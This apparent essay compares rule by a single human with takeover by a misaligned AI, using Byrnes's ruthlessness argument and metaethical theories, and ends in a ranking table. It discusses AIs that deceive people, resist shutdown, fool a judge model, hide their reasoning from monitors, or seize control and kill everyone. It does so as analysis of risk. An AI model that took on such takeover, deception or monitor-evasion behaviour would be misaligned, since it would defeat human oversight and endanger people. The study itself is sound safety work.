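As of November 2025, Carlsmith had not seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a really strange goal. AIs that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly seemed to do so to finish a task, to be helpful or harmless, or to survive. He still thinks it quite plausible that their motives would look alien if we understood them properly.

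### The argument for ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that a superintelligence would have none of our kindness unless somebody invented a way to build it in. Byrnes thinks an AI that could run a company for years or invent a new science would have only two ways to find actions that work. It can imitate people who already know what to do, or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that would fulfil them.

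Byrnes thinks today's language models aren't ruthless because they learn by imitating humans, which copies human decency along with human skill. Searching for whatever works does not preserve that decency. An AI that starts with "it's good if the human is happy" may end up drugging the human, and "it's bad to lie" may become "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes thinks imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so a superintelligence would have to rely on search.

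Byrnes imagines millions of AIs sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress as humans have, they would need to keep the ideas that worked and discard the rest. As they learned more from their own results, the influence of human writing would fade. If they started with 100 units of human learning and added 100 units of their own each century, the human part would be about 2 per cent of the total after 5,000 years. Byrnes expects the kindness they learned from us to be diluted in the same way.

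Humans also search for actions that get results, yet most of us aren't ruthless. Byrnes's explanation is that evolution gave our brains an unusual reward system that makes us care about friends and want to fit in. He is trying to work out how to give AIs something similar, but *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls this an unsolved problem.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of Byrnes's post, one commenter thinks it more likely than not that developers could keep AIs nice by repeating the character training as the AIs learn. Byrnes objects that this training works because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually are. If they usually lied, the same training would produce a liar. The further an AI moves from what it learned from human writing, the less reason developers have to expect the method to work. They could instead have an unchanging AI judge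 the one that is learning, but Byrnes thinks a clever enough AI would learn to fool the judge.

Another commenter argues that evolution made people kind by favouring those who seemed to be good allies, and that similar pressure could work on AIs. On this view, someone who only pretended to care about their friends would find the pretence hard to keep up and would end up with fewer close friends. Byrnes thinks lying is emotionally tiring but not intellectually difficult, since we can easily talk about a television character and then about the actor. To keep up a pretence, Byrnes argues, an AI would only have to work out what people were hoping to see.

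This argument depends heavily on the assumption that there are only two ways to do impressive things. The same commenter suggests a third, in which an AI might think for a long time, learn from its own conclusions and get better at noticing its mistakes, with reinforcement learning playing only a small part. Byrnes expects the AI's errors to build up until it was talking nonsense. Language models have done a good deal of original research since he wrote in February 2026, so his doubts about them look weaker. But developers also train these models heavily on results, so we can't tell from their success whether imitation alone would have been enough.

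### What a partly human AI might keep

An AI would probably keep some parts of the shared core more easily than others. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the curiosity that Alexander expects in almost any successor, though perhaps only as a way to complete tasks. Developers deliberately train models to be kind. Models learn a lot about beauty, play and family love from human writing, but hardly any task rewards them for enjoying a garden or loving a child. A partly human AI might therefore create a future with many discoveries and polite behavior, but have little interest in music.

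Human vices might also survive in an AI trained on human data. Developers will try to train in the virtues and leave out the vices, so Davidson may be right that AIs would have recognisable aims without our sadism or vengefulness. But the more an AI's mind comes from human writing, the less we can assume it has no grudges. Betley's model talked about enslaving humans, although its extra training consisted only of insecure code.

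Some motives a misaligned AI might have are neither human nor ambitious. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that an AI might mainly want a high score from whoever grades its work, which developers could easily provide. If such an AI took control, it might give itself the score and leave most of the universe alone. Alternatively, it might kill everyone who could lower the score and use every galaxy to guard it.

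### Near misses and alien goals

A *near miss* is an AI with goals close to human values but wrong in some important way. If it merely undervalued art, people might live very well under it. But a near miss could be worse than a paperclip maximizer, because it would have a reason to keep people around.

An AI that had learned to love being helpful might keep billions of people alive and constantly give them problems, because contented people rarely need help. An AI that valued human survival but not human happiness might never let anyone die, however much they suffered.

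no77e notes in *no77e's shortform* that if training already gets AIs very close to the right goals, we could conclude that only a little more work is needed, but also that the risk of suffering on a vast scale is large.

Whether a near miss is better than an alien AI can depend on how bad the near miss's worst outcome is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alien AI always produces a future worth 0. A near miss has a 70 per cent chance of producing one worth 50, a 20 per cent chance of one worth 0, and a 10 per cent chance of one worth −100. The near miss is better on average, at 25. If its worst outcome is instead worth −400, its average falls to −5, and the alien AI is the better choice.

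An AI would be most dangerous if it kept its interest in people but lost its sympathy for them. A cruel human ruler is worse than an indifferent one for the same reason. If Byrnes is right that a superintelligence would care about nothing we value, a human ruler would do better than the AI as long as they didn't create more misery than happiness. If a misaligned AI would instead be a character assembled from human writing, the outcome would depend heavily on which character it was, just as it would depend on which human took over.

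### Why today's models are weak evidence

We have only seen how models behave when people can correct or replace them, because no current model has had the chance to rule the world. Psychology experiments that give students power for an hour have the same limitation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion guesses that in simulated games Claude is more altruistic than the average Western person, but adds that a model has no money to lose and nothing to spend it on.

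Another commenter compares AIs with chain restaurants, which often give better service than small ones because they have more reputation to lose. An AI company has similar reasons to make its models polite. Those reasons would not apply to an AI that had escaped the company's control, because it would have no customers to keep.

An AI that takes over would also be unusual, because its training would have failed in at least one important respect. Signs of such a failure may become harder to see. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers will increasingly have to examine a model's internals instead of reading what it writes.

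Good behaviour is still some evidence. Carlsmith complains that some pessimists learn from every disturbing incident but never from the far more common cases in which a model behaves well in a new situation. If Mythos 5's attack is evidence about its successors, so are the many times Claude has helped someone when it could have done harm. But both are much better evidence about the next assistant than about an AI that no longer has to assist anyone.

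Researchers could get better evidence without giving an AI any real power. They could take one of Kutasov's well-behaved models, train it for a very long time on tasks that reward only results, and measure how much of its good behaviour remained. If most of it disappeared, Byrnes's prediction that kindness gets diluted would look much stronger. If it remained, and researchers found the same internal patterns behind it when nothing in the model's input suggested it was being watched, it would be harder to argue that a misaligned AI must lack everything we care about.

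## What the ranking assumes about the nature of value

Two people could know exactly what a human ruler and a misaligned AI would each do with the world and still disagree about which future was better. One might care most about happiness and the other about freedom, or one might think that moral questions have true answers while the other thinks the answers depend on what people want. The ruler being human matters only on some of these views.

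*Moral realists* think that some outcomes are better than others whatever anyone wants. In an example from Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), a realist thinks that Hitler would have been depraved even if everyone, including Hitler, had reflected on his conduct and approved of it. *Subjectivists* think "better" means better according to somebody's preferences. *Simple* subjectivists go by what that person prefers now, while *idealised* subjectivists go by what the person would prefer after *reflection*, which means revising one's values through information, argument and experience.

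### If there is a moral truth to find

A superintelligent AI might be better than any human at working out what is truly valuable, but a human ruler would have a superintelligent adviser and could ask it. If realism is true, the ranking depends mostly on who would ask what is valuable and act on the answer.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future. These readers expected the dictator to discover what makes a future valuable and then to want it. They may be right, but this would be a poor reason to prefer a human dictator to an AI. If any mind that thinks for long enough would discover what is valuable and come to want it, an AI should too.

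Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish wanting what is good, whatever that turns out to be, from wanting particular things one thinks are good. A ruler who wanted whatever is good would change his plans if his AI convinced him they were mistaken, but one who wanted a Christian galaxy, or a galaxy full of his descendants, would carry on. They doubt that whatever is good would attract most people, who they think mainly want more of the things they already like, including their own power. They note that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice.

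A ruler might also fail to see why a correct argument is convincing. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to trying to explain to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC why online privacy matters.

Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, a ruler might refuse to learn anything that would oblige him to give up what he enjoys, and if it doesn't, he could learn the truth and ignore it. An AI could also do either. Claude Mythos 5's attack showed that a model can recognise that an action is harmful and still take it.

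A human ruler might have one advantage over an AI without consciousness, which is knowing what pleasure and pain are like. This would matter on a theory Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, in which goodness is a property of experiences and having a good experience inclines us to believe that it is good. But the best experiences might be so alien that no human could have them.

Some realists expect intelligence to correct bad goals. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* questions the common assumption that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. If his indifference is a mistake, a very intelligent mind might notice similar mistakes in its own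 goals, and so might lose interest in making paperclips. The essay's author still gives AI about an 8 per cent chance of ending humanity.

Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the indifference of Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. She points out that if his feelings changed at midnight on Monday, his earlier self would be acting against his later one. We might then be objecting to this conflict rather than to the indifference itself.

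Even if some people would find the truth and follow it, a single ruler probably wouldn't be one of them. Suppose that one person in a million would. That makes 8,000 among eight billion people. If power were widely spread, they could bargain with everyone else for some of the galaxies, but a sole ruler would have nobody to bargain with. MacAskill used to expect a future in which humanity survives to achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value. He now expects 5 to 10 per cent, after working through arguments that include this kind of bargaining.

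### What evolution did to our values

Street argues that realists can't explain why humans would be any good at finding moral truth. Most people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should repay favours, and that they have reason to shun or punish people who harm them. Ancestors with these attitudes left more descendants. A realist has to say either that natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth or that it led us towards the truth.

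If the evolution of our values had nothing to do with the truth about value, we could reach that truth only by luck, like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. Reflection wouldn't help much, because we can question some of our values only by relying on others, and evolution shaped those too.

If evolution led us towards the truth, our ancestors must have survived partly because their moral beliefs were true. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Parents who believe they should feed their children will feed them, and the children will survive whether or not the belief is true.

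Realists have replied to both parts of Street's dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral truth are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that a realist can accept one side of the dilemma whether or not pleasure is good. If it is good, creatures that evolved to value it are right to do so, even though natural selection favoured them for other reasons.

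If Street is right, a realist has no reason to assume that a human ruler starts closer to the truth about value than an AI does. An AI trained on human writing might start with the same mistakes. Subjectivists avoid this problem because they think our evolved values help determine what is good. The argument for a human ruler therefore works best on the subjectivist view, where shared descent matters far more.

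But we can't count on shared descent to produce decent values. Street imagines humans who had evolved to be more like lions. Men would often feel that they ought to kill other men's children, and the mothers wouldn't resent them for it. Everyone would share these values, and a ruler who lacked them would seem inhuman.

### If "better" means what somebody prefers

According to simple subjectivism, a future shaped by a ruler is good only to the extent that the ruler wants the same things as the person judging it. Someone from the ruler's favourite nation might think that future wonderful, someone from a nation he hated might think it worse than extinction, and neither would be mistaken. Most people want themselves and their families to live, so they would choose a ruler who spared them over an AI that killed everyone. This is a strong reason to prefer the ruler, but it has little to do with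 whether distant galaxies would contain love or music.

An idealised subjectivist asks what the judge would want after reflecting, so the ruler's values would have to end up close to the judge's reflected values. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people's present agreement about goods such as health and wealth is little evidence that they would, partly because people have done so little moral reflection. Similarly, two people who start from the same spot must still be near each other after each walks 10 metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles.

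They also picture reflection as a partly random walk. If two people start at the same point on a line and each repeatedly takes one step left or right at random, they will typically be about 14 steps apart after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. A defender of the floor could reply that shared feelings, such as a dislike of pain, keep drawing people back. If each person also moved just 1 per cent of the way back to the starting point at every step, the typical gap would level off at about 10 steps.

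Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think shared human nature is enough to make people's values converge. It wouldn't settle utilitarians' disagreement over which state of mind is the most blissful, since the candidates include experiences nobody has had yet. People would also have to decide how to reflect, for example how far to trust their first intuitions and how much to care about consistency. Carlsmith notes that if the outcome of a person's reflection defines what is good, and reflection happens to lead that person to want as many bricks as possible, then making as many bricks as possible is good.

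People may also agree today partly because others pressure them to, and a ruler of the world would face no such pressure. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Habryka's argument is strongest if reflection leads humans to similar values but leads AIs to different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is less likely than either alternative, that hardly any minds converge or that many humans, aliens and AIs all do. They think the best futures are such a narrow target that human preferences alone couldn't guide everybody to it. Convergence would require something else, such as unusually convincing arguments, which should convince AIs too.

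However, a future can fall far short of the best and still be much better than nothing. The case against convergence therefore weakens hopes of a splendid future more than it weakens the claim that the future would at least be better than nothing. The main danger to that claim is that a ruler might, on reflection, come to want something terrible.

### A perfectly consistent torturer

The philosopher Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula" is a useful test of whether reflection rules out terrible values. This imaginary emperor wants to make people suffer. He has no false beliefs or conflicting values, so clear thinking would give him no reason to stop.

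Followers of Immanuel Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, think the emperor is impossible, because anyone who reasons properly must come to value other people. If they are right, long reflection would lead a cruel ruler to value others, but it would do the same for a cruel AI, since the argument applies to anything that can reason about what to do. Followers of David Hume think the emperor is possible and would have reasons to torture people. On their view, similarities between people's reasons depend on "the existence of a shared human nature", as Street puts it in a passage quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. But the emperor is human, so on this view neither reasoning well nor being human guarantees decency.

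Street accepts that such an emperor is possible. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a summary of her reply to the legal theorist Ronald Dworkin, lists four points she makes to lessen the shock.

- Hardly any real person would be so consistent. This is reassuring about ordinary tyrants, but obedient AI could help a ruler to remove the contradictions in his values, including any that held his cruelty back.
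- His values might seem less strange if we could imagine him in full detail. This may help us to understand him, but it would not help his victims.
- His reasons are not ours, so we can still condemn him. We could say the same of a misaligned AI.
- We would be entitled to stop him. Nobody could stop a ruler with lasting control of the world.

Other followers of Hume try to exclude someone like Caligula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes two attempts. James Lenman thinks people have to justify themselves by deliberating with others over time, and he regards such a person as evidence of political collapse rather than of failed reasoning. Dale Dorsey appeals to humanity's shared evaluative nature, and argues that an immoral person is socially dysfunctional and defeats his own purposes. Critics object that Dorsey assumes the agreement he needs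 to establish. Both proposals also seem weakest when applied to a world ruler, who would have no equals to deliberate with and could do without the cooperation that antisocial people normally lose.

Street has since explored a more hopeful idea. Every agent has attachments it can lose, and she suggests that compassion, understood partly through Buddhist thought, might be the best response to this problem for every agent. If so, a ruler who feared losing his friends might become compassionate, but an AI with attachments would have the same reason to.

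### Pleasure, satisfied preferences and lists

The ranking of the two futures also depends on which account of wellbeing one accepts. *Hedonists* count only how good a life feels. Suppose a misaligned AI kills all eight billion humans, each of whom would have had 40 more happy years, and then creates a trillion conscious minds that are just as happy. The victims lose 320 billion happy years, but the new minds would together live that many in about four months. A hedonist who adds up happiness would think this future far better than one with a human ruler and a court of 1,000 delighted friends.

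*Preference* theorists ask whether people get what they want. An AI could easily meet this standard by creating minds that want only to count to a hundred, while the ruler's courtiers might want many things he forbids. But some preference theorists think that creating a desire and then satisfying it adds nothing, and that what matters is satisfying the desires people already have. These theorists would object strongly to the AI's killing everyone and would usually prefer a ruler who let people live.

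*List* theorists think that several things, such as love, knowledge and friendship, are good for us whether or not we enjoy or want them. The shared core is such a list, so this standard suits the argument for the human ruler well. Blissful minds that knew and loved nothing would score badly. But minds like those in Alexander's happy scenario might score higher than the ruler's court, because a mind doesn't have to be human to have the things on the list. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a society whose members were blissful and wise could satisfy both hedonists and list theorists. It would also be an attractive choice for anyone unsure which theory is right.

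Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would rank a lifeless universe over almost any human ruler's future.

### Is it favouritism to prefer humans?

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital minds. Alexander, who objects to AI replacing humans by force, imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, more advanced than we are, and have hopes like ours. He expects even Page would side with the humans, because the aliens' superiority would give them no right to our lives and property. This is as good a reason to resist a violent ruler as it is to resist a violent AI.

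We can only judge from the values we have, as Street's account of reflection supports, since we always use some of our values to assess the others. People often use this point to defend a preference for human values, but judging from human values doesn't commit us to favouring humans. Many people care about whether animals suffer, and they could care in the same way about a happy AI.

Imagine that an AI and a human ruler would create equally conscious, loving and free populations. Someone who still preferred the human would be favouring their own species, while someone who had no preference must have been treating "human" as evidence that a mind would create such a population. Habryka uses it as evidence in this way, so his argument isn't favouritism. But evidence about what real AIs are like could then outweigh the fact that they aren't human.

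Giving up all preference for humans could lead us to put human interests far below those of animals or AI systems. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argue that the general principles in three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI invite this conclusion, and that the books play it down. Some readers will take this as a reason to keep some loyalty to our species, but a ruler could use the same reasoning to defend loyalty to his own nation or family at everyone else's expense.

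### Freedom and the right to rule

A ruler could use his AI to choose everybody's husband or wife, and it might choose so well that there was more love than before. Anyone who counted only the love would call this an improvement. Many of us would object that people should make this choice for themselves, even if they sometimes choose badly.

A liberal society tolerates paperclip makers who obey its laws, and Carlsmith would extend the same tolerance to peaceful strangers. He imagines a human who wakes up in a peaceful alien civilisation that makes paperclips and has little happiness but no suffering. He thinks the human should probably leave the aliens alone, even if the human could take over and create a world with much more fun.

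By this standard, what matters is how a ruler or an AI treats people, so a ruler can't justify seizing the world by promising to fill it with love and beauty. An AI that killed everyone would be worse than a ruler who let most people live, but an AI that took only distant galaxies and left humans to govern themselves would be better than a ruler who controlled everyone. Some philosophers go further and say that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere at will, even if he never does, which would mean that nobody is free under even the kindest permanent ruler.

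This doesn't make extinction better than living under a ruler. Some people would rather die than live without freedom, but they have no right to make that choice for everyone else.

The table shows which future is better by each standard. Unless noted otherwise, it compares a future under a ruler who isn't especially cruel with one in which an AI has killed everyone.

| Standard | Ranking it supports |
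|---|---|
| Realism, if the truth moves any capable mind | Little difference in what they go on to create |
| Realism, if minds can ignore the truth | Whichever is more willing to follow it, which nobody knows |
| Simple subjectivism | The ruler, for most people he would spare |
| Idealised subjectivism, if only humans converge | The ruler, by a wide margin |
| Idealised subjectivism, if few minds converge | Depends on the particular ruler and AI |
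| Total pleasure | Whichever creates more happiness, possibly the AI |
| Satisfying the preferences people already have | Usually the ruler |
| A list that includes love and knowledge | The ruler, unless the AI creates minds that have these goods |
| Preventing suffering above all | The AI, if its universe is lifeless |
| Freedom and legitimacy | The ruler, though an AI that left people to govern themselves would be better |
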